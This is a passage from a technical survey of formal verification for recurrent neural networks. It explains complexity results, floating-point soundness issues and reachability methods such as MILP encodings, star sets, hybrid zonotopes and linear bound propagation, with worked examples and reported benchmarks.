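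This sum reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at 0 and 1. Give class A a constant score of 0, and class B the score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} |x_i - 0.5| - \frac{m}{2} - (\text{sum of the clause neurons})$$

Class B's score is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if every coordinate is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A tie counts as a failure, so the network is robust exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. A fast, sound and complete verifier would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

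Bournez and colleagues report that finding a failing input is NP-complete even for ReLU networks only three or four neurons wide, if they may have many layers. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its difficulty with two is unknown. Unrolling a recurrent network turns every frame into a layer, so even a small cell can be difficult to verify on a long sequence. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

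### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

Sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function, so fixing the activation pattern does not make the problem linear. We can still write a sigmoid neuron as an equation. With pre-activation $z$ and output $y$,

$$y \cdot (1 + e^z) = e^z$$

An algorithm that decides all statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function would therefore decide robustness for sigmoid and tanh networks of fixed length. It would also work for LSTMs, whose gates add only multiplications. Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac et al., 2023) surveys the consequences for networks. One earlier result shows that sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer are decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's question.

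Bollig shows that the link also runs the other way for a rich enough language of requirements. If statements may combine networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the function $\ln(1+x)$ for positive $x$, they can express logarithms. For $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln r = \mathrm{sig}^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \ln(1 + r)$$

Swapping the logarithm's input and output defines the exponential, and the two together with addition define multiplication, since $r \cdot s = e^{\ln r + \ln s}$ for positive $r$ and $s$. An algorithm that decides all such statements would therefore solve Tarski's problem. Deciding robustness alone may be easier, because a robustness claim uses only a small part of that language.

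The difficulty disappears if the verifier may be slightly imprecise. Bournez and colleagues study a version with a tolerance $\delta$. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within $\delta$ of the failure region, and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. In between, either answer will do. The algorithm can then compute sigmoid and tanh to enough decimal places without having to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. This version is NP-complete for networks six neurons wide with any of the common smooth activation functions, so it is as hard as the exact question for ReLU. The theorem covers networks that apply one activation function to weighted sums, so it does not directly cover the products in an LSTM.

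### Finite precision and $2^{1024}$ states

Reachability is decidable, even for sequences of any length, when each number has a fixed number of bits, because the network then has finitely many states. There are still far too many to list. A plain cell with 32 hidden neurons of 32 bits each has up to $2^{1024}$ states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. An LSTM of the same size has up to $2^{2048}$, because it also has a cell state.

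A program can determine whether a bad state is reachable without storing a list of the states. The shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than $2^{1024}$ steps. The program tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether one route of half the length leads to it and another leads on from it to the bad state. It splits each half in the same way until it reaches single steps. This requires 1,024 levels of halving, and at each level the program stores only a start, a midpoint and an end. With 1,024-bit states, it needs about 0.4 megabytes of memory in total. But it would take far too long to run in practice, because it may have to try all $2^{1024}$ midpoints at every level.

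The idea comes from Savitch's theorem, and it places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, proved that deciding whether a "diagonal" state-space model with a fixed number of bits accepts any string is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and as hard as any problem there. Six bits per number are enough to make the problem this hard. In a state-space model, the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that may depend on the frame, and feed-forward networks between layers do the nonlinear computation. In the diagonal type, each coordinate of the old state affects only the same coordinate of the new one.

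The table below shows how limits on time and precision change the difficulty. In the third and fourth rows, the difficulty depends on how the limit $T$ is written, because a 20-digit binary number can represent a million steps.

| Limit | ReLU network fed its own output (Bournez and colleagues) | Diagonal state-space model (Alsmann and Lange) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits per number grow with the logarithm of the length | Not studied | Undecidable |
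| At most $T$ steps, with $T$ written as $T$ marks | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most $T$ steps, with $T$ written in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXP |
| Fixed number of bits, any length | Not studied | PSPACE-complete |

NEXP is like NP except that checking a proof may take exponentially long. Local robustness falls in the NP row because the query contains the original sequence and so already lists all $T$ frames. Finite precision doesn't change this, since the proof of a failure is the altered sequence.

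### What finite-precision cells can compute

The Turing machine simulation requires unlimited precision. Each symbol on a stack takes two bits, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 15 symbols. They found that without unlimited precision, the common recurrent cells differ mainly in their ability to count.

An LSTM can count in a single coordinate of its cell state. With the forget and input gates both at 1, and a candidate of +1 or −1 that depends on the item just read, the update becomes

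$$c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$$

When the input gate is 0, the count doesn't change. These gate values are at the ends of their range, where large weights keep them. A plain cell with ReLU can also count, using one neuron for increases and another for decreases. A plain cell with tanh cannot, because its hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so the values for larger counts get closer together until the available precision can't distinguish them. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler gated cell that averages its old hidden state with new content, has the same limitation.

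Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM worked up to 256 of each, and its cell state rose and fell with the count. The GRU made mistakes even on lengths it had trained on. For more than 38 a's, it also accepted strings with one extra b. On random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. The LSTM failed beyond 256 because its gates were not quite at 0 or 1, so it might add 0.99 for an a but subtract only 0.98 for a b.

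In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) proved theorems about this difference for idealised "saturated" networks. They multiply all the weights by a number that grows without limit, so that sigmoid and tanh become step functions, and count how many different states a network can reach on strings of up to $n$ items. For plain tanh cells and GRUs, the number stays below a fixed limit however long the strings are, so these cells reduce to finite automata. For LSTMs it grows like a power of $n$, as it does for a machine with counters. An LSTM can also make its next update depend on whether a counter is at 0, which lets it compute functions that no weighted automaton (a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers) can. They conjecture that the same ranking holds for ordinary trained networks, and their experiments support this.

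Even an LSTM has finitely many states in 32-bit floating point, where a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at $2^{24}$ (16,777,216). Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that plain cells with finite precision accept exactly the languages that DFAs accept. Their construction uses one ReLU neuron for each pair of a state and a letter to imitate a DFA. The hierarchy is still useful because it indicates how large the automaton has to be. To check strings with up to 256 a's, a DFA needs at least 257 states to count them, while the LSTM needs one number.

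According to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest difference between a finite-precision network and a probabilistic automaton on a finite set of strings.

### Proofs over real numbers and floating-point programs

The program that runs a network rounds after every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, the answer is 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ has no exact representation. Reordering the sum as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Suppose a network computes class A's score with the first sum and gives class B a constant score of 0.5. A proof over the real numbers shows that A wins by 0.5, but the program outputs B.

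Ordinary trained networks do not have weights like these, but robustness proofs for them can fail too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to the robustness claims that a verifier, complete in theory, had made about a trained network. They also built networks that make an incomplete verifier return wrong answers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar attacks, which succeeded on over 50% of certified inputs for random linear classifiers and up to 15% for a neural network. The rounding errors were sometimes as small as $10^{-13}$. An error that small matters only when the margin is close to 0, but an attacker can look for such inputs, and anyone who searches for the largest radius that a verifier will certify also pushes the margin toward 0.

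These experiments did not involve recurrent networks, where a rounding error at one step also passes through the recurrent weights into the next. Errors from earlier steps fade if the cell shrinks differences between states, but if it multiplies part of its state by 4 at each step, as the simulated stack does, an error of $2^{-24}$ in that part grows to 1 in 12 steps.

Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model the arithmetic either exactly or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. Exact modelling treats the network as the finite-state machine it is, and usually takes too much computation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends the conservative approach of interval arithmetic with outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the true value. To cover the deployed network,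 the bounds must also allow for its rounding at each operation, in whatever order the hardware adds the numbers. A simpler variant bounds the total rounding error in the scores and issues a certificate only if the proven margin is larger than any change this error could make to it.

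## Exact analysis of sequences of fixed length

Most of the $2^{nT}$ linear programs that would decide robustness for a ReLU network are unnecessary. If simple bounds, such as boxes, show that a neuron's pre-activation is positive for every allowed sequence, its ReLU always returns its input unchanged. If they show that the pre-activation is negative, the ReLU always outputs 0. A ReLU is undecided if the bounds allow both signs, and only undecided ReLUs require two cases. With $m$ undecided ReLUs in the unrolled network, at most $2^m$ cases remain. An exact method can leave those cases to a solver or keep a separate set of hidden states for each.

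### Binary variables for undecided ReLUs

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. It can describe a ReLU exactly. Let the pre-activation $z$ lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, let $y$ be the output, and let $\delta$ be 0 or 1. A common form of the encoding is

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq u\,\delta, \qquad y \leq z - l(1 - \delta)$$

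With $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $y = z$, and the first then requires $z \geq 0$. With $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$, and the second requires $z \leq 0$. In the toy network, a radius of 1.2 lets the first frame range from −0.2 to 2.2, so the ReLU that computes $p_1$ can be active or inactive and needs one binary variable, with $l = -0.2$ and $u = 2.2$.

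To check robustness, we write down these inequalities for every neuron at every step, add the limits on the frames, and look for a solution in which another class scores at least as high as the original. If there is no such solution for any other class, the input is robust. Otherwise, the solution contains the failing sequence.

Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting each $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1. The four inequalities then describe a triangle around the graph of the ReLU, whose upper edge is

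$$y \leq \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example above, the relaxed program allows $y$ to be as large as 0.18 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. If the relaxed program has no solution, the search ends. Otherwise, the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and solves the two smaller problems in the same way. It drops a branch if its relaxed program has no solution.

### An agent that balances a pendulum

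Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this encoding to recurrent networks, which no earlier method they knew of could verify. Their network is an agent that reads a sequence of observations and outputs an action. The action changes the environment, and the agent observes the result.

The program checks two kinds of bounded temporal formula. $\mathsf{X}^k C$ means that the condition $C$ holds after $k$ steps, and $C_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\leq k}\,C_2$ means that $C_2$ holds within $k$ steps and $C_1$ holds until then. The conditions are comparisons between numbers in the environment's state, joined by "or". For example, $\mathsf{X}^5(x_0 \leq 10)$ means that a cart is at most 10 units along its track after five steps. To check $\mathsf{X}^k C$, the program collects the constraints for all $k$ steps, adds the negation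 of $C$, and uses the solver to look for a solution. To check $C_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\leq k}\,C_2$, it runs the solver at every step, and can stop early once $C_2$ holds on every remaining run.

There are two ways to unroll the network. "Input on start" multiplies all the frames by the input weights in the first layer and carries the products forward until they are needed. "Input on demand" carries the frames themselves forward and multiplies each one at its time step. Both methods compute the same function, but the test agent had 16 hidden neurons and read two numbers per frame, so "input on start" had to carry 16 numbers for each waiting frame instead of two.

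The agent had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force at each step. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the pendulum's equations with a small ReLU network, so that linear constraints could describe the environment as well as the agent. The pendulum started up to $\pi/64$ radians to the right of vertical, possibly moving further right. They checked whether it could be more than $\varepsilon$ to the left of vertical after a given number of steps, for four values of $\varepsilon$ between $\pi/70$ and $\pi/10$.

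| Steps | Constraints, input on start | Seconds, input on start | Constraints, input on demand | Seconds, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,101 | 0.37–7.2 | 1,971 | 0.18–5.4 |
| 6 | 7,211 | 3.3–74 | 3,736 | 0.36–14 |
| 7 | 10,186 | 54–208 | 4,866 | 0.48–32 |
| 8 | 13,881 | 240–693 | 6,181 | 0.66–0.70 |

Akintunde and colleagues conclude that input on demand is faster in all cases. Their measured times support this from four steps on, but at two and three steps input on demand was slightly slower in five of the eight tests. The time fell from 32 seconds at seven steps to under one second at eight, probably because the answer changed from true to false. The solver needs only one failing run to refute a property, but must rule out all of them to prove it. In one failing run, at three steps, the agent pushed the pendulum left every time as it fell to the left.

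These times don't transfer directly to sequence classifiers. The agent acts at every step, so for each step $n$ the algorithm adds a new unrolling of length $n$, and eight steps require $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ copies of the cell. A classifier that gives one output, at the end, needs only eight. But in the pendulum test only the starting angle and speed are free, because the network and the environment determine everything afterwards, whereas a ball around each frame leaves every number in every frame free.

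### A temporal logic over vector sequences

The formulas of Akintunde and colleagues describe the environment's states and cannot be nested. Liang and colleagues define a richer logic, LTL$_f$[x], whose formulas describe the sequences that enter and leave the network. It extends linear temporal logic on finite sequences with a symbol $x$ for the vector at the current position. We build terms from $x$ by multiplying by a matrix, adding terms or constants, and moving to the next position with the operator $\mathsf{X}$, so that $\mathsf{X}x$ is the next vector. A basic formula compares two terms. Larger formulas use "not", "or", "next" and "until", with "eventually" ($\mathsf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathsf{G}$) as abbreviations.

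Local robustness takes one formula for the input and one for the output. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $L_\infty$ norm around the frames $x_{0,1}, \dots, x_{0,T}$, the input formula is

$$\bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \left( -\varepsilon \leq \mathsf{X}^{t-1}x - x_{0,t} \leq \varepsilon \right)$$

where the inequalities apply to each coordinate and $\mathsf{X}^{t-1}x$ is the frame at step $t$. In the output formula, $x$ stands for the vector of scores. If $j$ is the original class and $e_i$ is the vector that picks out the score of class $i$, it says, for every other class $i$,

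$$(e_j - e_i)^\top\, \mathsf{X}^{T-1}x > 0$$

For a classifier that must keep the same answer at every step, the formula is instead $\mathsf{G}\,((e_j - e_i)^\top x > 0)$. The looser requirement that an alarm be raised at step $t$ or at most two steps later can be written as $\mathsf{X}^{t-1}(a \vee \mathsf{X}a \vee \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}a)$, where $a$ is the formula that holds when the alarm class has the highest score.

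Past the end of the sequence, $x$ counts as the zero vector, so the formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathsf{X}x \geq x)$ does not express that a sequence never decreases. For example, it is false on 1, 2, 3, because at the last position it requires $0 \geq 3$. When Liang and colleagues test a property of increasing sequences, they list the comparisons between neighbouring frames explicitly.

### From a formula to polyhedra

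A polyhedron is the set of solutions of a list of linear inequalities. Liang and colleagues prove that the sequences of length $k$ that satisfy a formula always form a union of finitely many polyhedra, which they call a bundle. The proof is a translation. Put the $k$ frames end to end to get one long vector $y$. At position $i$, replace $x$ with the $i$-th block of $y$, and replace $\mathsf{X}x$ with the block after it. "Until" becomes a list of alternatives, one for each position at which its second part could come true. For a sequence of three numbers, the formula "below 1 until above 2" becomes

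$$(y_1 > 2) \;\vee\; (y_1 < 1 \wedge y_2 > 2) \;\vee\; (y_1 < 1 \wedge y_2 < 1 \wedge y_3 > 2)$$

which is a union of three polyhedra. No temporal operators are left, and a program that handles linear inequalities can do the rest.

The ball around each frame is a single polyhedron, but a short formula can produce a very large bundle of polyhedra. The formula "always at most −1 or at least 1" allows two separate ranges for every number, so it produces eight polyhedra for a sequence of three numbers and over a million for a sequence of 20.

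### Splitting a polyhedron at a ReLU

Liang and colleagues' program then carries the bundle of polyhedra through the network, one layer and one time step at a time. It stores each polyhedron as a list of corners, plus a list of directions if it is unbounded. The weighted sums only move the corners. The ReLUs are harder to compute, and the program applies them one coordinate at a time.

Applying ReLU to the first coordinate of the triangle with corners $(1, 3)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 4)$ turns one polyhedron into a bundle of two, one of which has a lower dimension. The line where the first coordinate is 0 cuts two sides of the triangle, at $(0, 3.5)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. The part to the right of the line is a quadrilateral, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The part to the left collapses onto the line and becomes the segment from $(0, 1.5)$ to $(0, 4)$. The top of this segment extends beyond the quadrilateral,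 so no single polyhedron equals the result.

The number of corners also grows. New corners can appear wherever a line between a corner on one side and a corner on the other crosses the plane, so $d_1$ corners on one side and $d_2$ on the other can produce about $d_1 d_2$ new ones. Repeated over $k$ time steps and $L$ layers, counting the input layer, this gives a worst case of

$$v_0^{\,2^{k(L-1)}}$$

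corners, where $v_0$ is the number at the start. For a network with four layers and six steps, the number of corners can square 18 times. Starting from two corners, that gives a number with 78,914 digits. Even this bound looks too low, because it allows one squaring for each layer and step, while a layer applies a separate ReLU for every neuron.

To limit the number of corners, the program encloses a polyhedron in a simpler one. It starts from a simplex, which has the fewest corners possible for its dimension, and cuts pieces off until the shape reaches a maximum number of corners or a chosen precision. The enclosing polyhedron has the same dimension as the original, which the sampling part of the method requires.

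After this step the output set may be too large, so it may contain outputs that break the requirement but that no allowed input produces. The program checks such outputs by working backward. A positive output of a ReLU can only come from the same number, an output of 0 can come from any number that is 0 or less, and a negative output is impossible. If the suspect outputs trace back to an allowed input, the failure is genuine. Tracing whole regions backward also multiplies their number, so the program traces a limited sample of points and stops when none is left. This saves time but makes a finding of no genuine failure less reliable, because every sampled point may be ruled out even though another point in the same region traces back to an allowed input. If the enlarged output set already meets the requirement, no backward check is needed and the proof is safe.

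*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, applies a related method to networks trained on the decision-making tasks that neuroscientists give to people and animals. According to Liang and colleagues, this method also propagates polytopes (bounded polyhedra) and adds an analysis of fixed points.

### Tests on networks with random weights

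Liang and colleagues tested five small networks with randomly generated weights. The table lists the three they used for robustness, with the width of each layer from input to output.

| Layer widths | Steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-3-3-2 | 3 | 1 second |
| 2-7-10-10-7-3 | 3 | 6 seconds |
| 8-6-6-2 | 6 | 15 seconds |

The 8-6-6-2 network has the largest frames and the longest sequence, but its robustness tests changed the entries of only one frame, by up to 0.1 and in one direction. That region has $2^8 = 256$ corners. The usual perturbation set, a ball around all six frames, has 48 free variables and so $2^{48} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$ corners before the first ReLU, which is too many for a program that stores every corner.

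On the smallest network, the tests did include changes to every frame. Changing one of the six numbers in the sequence by 0.06 was enough to change the class. The program checked temporal properties on the two remaining networks, taking under half a second for each property. One property covered every sequence of three numbers, however large, whose first number is at most its second. The program proved that class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 on all these sequences. This set is unbounded, so no perturbation ball can cover it. When a property failed, the program also estimated how often it holds.

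For the 8-6-6-2 network, enclosing the polyhedra in simpler ones cut the time from 13.7–15.4 seconds to 1.1–1.2 seconds, with about 2% more memory. However, the fast runs also discarded polyhedra of low dimension, which Liang and colleagues permit only for estimating proportions. A failing output can lie in such a polyhedron, as the segment's endpoint $(0, 4)$ does in the triangle example, so the shorter times do not apply to robustness proofs.

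Random weights are enough to test whether a program runs and returns sensible answers, but they are a poor guide to how it would perform on a trained classifier. Training affects the margins and the number of undecided ReLUs, and that number largely determines how much computation the analysis needs. A random network also has not learned to classify anything, so tests on it cannot show whether correct classifications are robust.

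### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, store sets of hidden states in a form that needs no corners. A star set consists of a centre $c$, some vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a list of linear inequalities:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \leq d \,\}$$

A weighted sum changes only the centre and the vectors. Each new frame adds its own variables $\alpha$. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around six frames of eight numbers can be described with 48 variables and 96 inequalities, although it has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ corners.

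In the toy network with a radius of 0.2, write each frame as $x_t = 1 + 0.2\alpha_t$, with $\alpha_t$ between −1 and 1. After three steps,

$$p_3 = 3 + 0.2(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3), \qquad q_3 = 2 + 0.2(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$$

The shared variables cancel in the difference, leaving $1 + 0.2\alpha_3$, which is always above the 0.5 required for class A. The star preserves the relation between $p_3$ and $q_3$, which boxes lose.

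At an undecided ReLU, the exact method splits the star in two. One half gets the inequality $z \geq 0$ and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets $z < 0$, and its output coordinate becomes 0. With $n$ hidden neurons and $p$ output neurons that also use ReLU, there may be $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps. Tran and colleagues describe this as avoiding unrolling. The program never builds the unrolled network, but each final star has variables for every frame and inequalities for every split that produced it, so it contains the same relations as the unrolled network.

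Because the variables always refer to the original frames, the exact method can return every failing sequence in the perturbation set. In the toy network with a radius of 0.6, a sequence fails exactly when $0.5 + 0.6\alpha_3 \leq 0$, which means that its last frame is 0.5 or less.

Tran and colleagues tested the exact method on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer. Each of the 25 inputs repeated one random vector of 40 numbers at every step, and each number at each step could change by up to 0.01.

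| Steps | Inputs not robust, out of 25 | Most stars for one input | Median time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 9 | 34 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 6 | 377 | 0.06 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 12 | 4,181 | 0.18 | 377.53 |

For ten of the 25 inputs, a single star was still enough after 20 steps, while one input needed 4,181 stars and over six minutes. The average running time at 20 steps was about a tenth of what the program of Akintunde and colleagues needed on the same network, but times varied so much between inputs that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Robustness at one length does not imply robustness at another, since one of the inputs was robust at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 and 20.

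The 12 failures at 20 steps contradict an earlier result from the invariant method of Jacoby and colleagues, which avoids unrolling and had reported this network robust on all 25 inputs for every length from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues found that the method's program still reported all 25 as robust when they raised the radius a hundredfold, to 1. If both programs checked the same claim, the earlier proofs are wrong. Anyone can test this by running the network on one of the failing sequences.

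For larger networks, Tran and colleagues used an inexact version, which never splits. It encloses each undecided ReLU in the triangle described above, keeps a single star, and returns "unknown" when it finds no proof. Both versions are sound, but only the exact one is complete. The program can compute the triangles' bounds $l$ and $u$ precisely with two linear programs per neuron or estimate them quickly. A setting called the relaxation factor fixes the share of neurons that get only the estimate. One of the networks had two recurrent layers of four neurons and five ordinary layers of 32. At 20 steps, precise bounds gave proofs for 21 of the 25 inputs in 509 seconds on average, and quick estimates gave 12 in 0.43 seconds. Over six networks and all lengths from 2 to 20, the inexact method proved 2,463 of 2,850 cases with precise bounds and 1,978 with quick estimates.

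### Hybrid zonotopes

Instead of thousands of stars, a program can store a single hybrid zonotope, as Zhang and Xu (2026) do in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. A hybrid zonotope is a set of sums of fixed vectors, some multiplied by numbers between −1 and 1 and others by switches, which are either −1 or 1. The multipliers must also satisfy given linear equations. For example, with one number $\xi$ and one switch $b$, $\xi + 2b$ gives the two intervals $[-3, -1]$ and $[1, 3]$. With $m$ switches, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to $2^m$ separate pieces.

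Each undecided ReLU adds one switch, four continuous multipliers and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of undecided ReLUs, whereas the number of stars can double with each one. But the verifier still has to handle the separate cases when it checks whether the set touches a forbidden region, because it must solve a mixed-integer program with all those switches.

The user can limit the number of switches. The program then ranks the undecided ReLUs across all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, $-lu/2$. It gives switches to those with the largest areas and encloses the rest in triangles. If the limit is at least the number of undecided ReLUs, the result is exact. A lower limit gives a larger set that is still sound for proofs, and raising the limit never makes the set larger.

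Zhang and Xu store each starting state with the state it leads to after $t$ steps. These pairs can be used to find the states reachable from given starting states, or all the starting states that lead to a given set of final states. Working backward is useful when a proof fails, because it describes every unsafe starting state.

Zhang and Xu's main test was a control problem with two carts on springs. A recurrent network with four hidden neurons imitated the carts and another with eight imitated the controller, and each network's output was the other's input. Like the pendulum, the carts took no outside input after the start, so the test involved four free numbers in total. The states reached at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 involved 3, 5, 6 and 9 undecided ReLUs, so a limit of nine switches made every set exact. With a limit of two, the sets were visibly larger but still contained the exact ones.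 Zhang and Xu give no running times and list computational efficiency as future work.

*Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks*, a 2025 journal article by Choi and colleagues, develops the star method further. According to Zhang and Xu, it improves scalability with sparse star sets.

### Why longer sequences are harder

If on average $u$ ReLUs are undecided at each step, the network unrolled over $T$ steps has $uT$ undecided ReLUs and up to $2^{uT}$ cases. Doubling $T$ squares this bound. With two undecided ReLUs per step, there are up to about a million cases for 10 steps and about a trillion for 20.

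For two of the inputs tested by Tran and colleagues, the number of stars follows this rule exactly, with 32 at 10 steps and 1,024 at 20. For the input with the most stars, the number grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step. Growth is often slower than the worst case because some combinations of cases are impossible. For example, if one neuron's pre-activation is positive at one step, another's may have to be positive at the next.

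Long sequences can be harder to analyse than this count suggests, for two reasons. The set of possible hidden states may widen from step to step, leaving more ReLUs undecided later in the sequence. Each case is also a larger problem, since a star after 20 steps of 40 numbers each has 800 variables. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), from which Akintunde and colleagues take part of their encoding, reports that running time for networks without a loop likewise depended mainly on the size of the input region and the number of variables, especially binary ones.

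A smaller radius reduces the computation needed because the bounds fix more of the ReLUs as active or inactive. If the radius is small enough and no pre-activation on the original sequence is exactly 0, the bounds fix every ReLU, and one linear program per rival class gives the exact answer at any sequence length. The difficult queries are those with intermediate radii, which are too large for the bounds to fix every ReLU but too small for a failing sequence to be easy to find.

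All of these methods rely on the ReLU being piecewise linear, so they cannot analyze sigmoid, tanh or LSTM cells exactly. Zhang and Xu suggest approximating other activation functions with hybrid zonotopes, but the resulting sets would not be exact.

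## Proofs by bounding the hidden state

An exact method may need a separate case for every combination of undecided ReLUs, and it cannot analyse tanh or the sigmoid. A verifier can avoid both problems by enclosing all the reachable hidden states at each step in one simple shape. Its running time then grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but it may return "unknown" for a robust input. How often that happens depends largely on the shape.

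The toy network from the first section is too simple to show the difference, because none of its pre-activations changes sign at a radius of 0.2. Take another small network, whose first frame is a single number $x_1$. The recorded value is 0.1 and the radius is 0.2, so $x_1$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After one step the hidden state has three entries:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1)$$

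The next step reads these entries and computes the margin

$$m = a + b - c + 1.1$$

Since $x_1 + 1$ is always positive, $c$ equals $x_1 + 1$. The sum $a + b$ is $|x_1|$, so the margin is $m = |x_1| - x_1 + 0.1$. It equals 0.1 when $x_1 \ge 0$ and is larger when $x_1 < 0$, so the network is robust.

### Boxes and zonotopes

Boxes give $a$ the interval $[0, 0.3]$, $b$ the interval $[0, 0.1]$ and $c$ the interval $[0.9, 1.3]$. The lowest margin they allow is $0 + 0 - 1.3 + 1.1 = -0.2$, so the proof fails. No input produces this margin, because $a = 0$ requires $x_1 \leq 0$ and $c = 1.3$ requires $x_1 = 0.3$.

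A zonotope is a star set whose variables range from −1 to 1 with no further inequalities. It can express the link between $x_1 = 0.1 + 0.2\xi_1$ and $c = 1.1 + 0.2\xi_1$ because both contain the variable $\xi_1$.

An undecided ReLU needs an enclosure. For a pre-activation between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, Albarghouthi puts the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. The lower line goes through the origin, and the upper one joins the two ends of the graph. A new variable gives the position between them. For $a$, the slope is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, and for $b$, whose pre-activation $-x_1$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.25:

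$$a = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.0375 + 0.0375\,\xi_2, \qquad b = -0.25\,x_1 + 0.0375 + 0.0375\,\xi_3$$

The margin becomes $0.125 - 0.1\xi_1 + 0.0375\xi_2 + 0.0375\xi_3$, which is at least −0.05. This bound is much closer to the true minimum than −0.2, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

A zonotope is not always tighter than a box. The expression for $a$ can go as low as −0.075, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Every undecided ReLU also adds a variable, so the description gets longer at each time step. Albarghouthi notes that practical verifiers limit the number of variables by dropping some, which makes the zonotope larger.

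General polyhedra can use the triangle from the previous section, the smallest convex shape around an undecided ReLU. In the example, the triangles require $a \geq 0$, $a \geq x_1$, $b \geq 0$ and $b \geq -x_1$, which is enough to prove the exact minimum of 0.1. But a verifier that uses the triangles has to solve a linear program for each bound.

### Two lines around each neuron

Many verifiers of recurrent networks use a shape between these two. For each neuron, they keep an interval and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper. Ryou and colleagues build on DeepPoly, a domain of this kind in which the linear bounds may refer only to earlier neurons. This restriction lets the verifier compute bounds by repeated substitution instead of solving linear programs.

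For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. It joins the two ends of the graph, so no valid upper line is lower anywhere on the interval.

Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, since it is at most $z$ for positive $z$ and at most 0 for negative $z$. Lin and Hong take $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, as in the zonotope.

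Tanh bends upward for negative $z$ and downward for positive $z$. If the interval contains only positive numbers, the curve lies above the chord between its ends and below each of its tangents, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent, for example at the midpoint, is the upper line. For an interval of negative numbers, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a positive point $d$. At that point the slope of the line equals the slope of tanh:

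$$\frac{\tanh d - \tanh l}{d - l} = 1 - \tanh^2 d$$

No simple formula gives $d$, but a binary search finds it to any accuracy. The search should stop slightly to the right of $d$, where tangents still lie above the curve. If $d$ is greater than $u$, the chord is the upper line. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a negative point. If that point is outside the interval, the chord is the lower line. The sigmoid has the same shape, so the same construction works. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) describes CROWN, a general method that uses linear bounds for ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and arctan.

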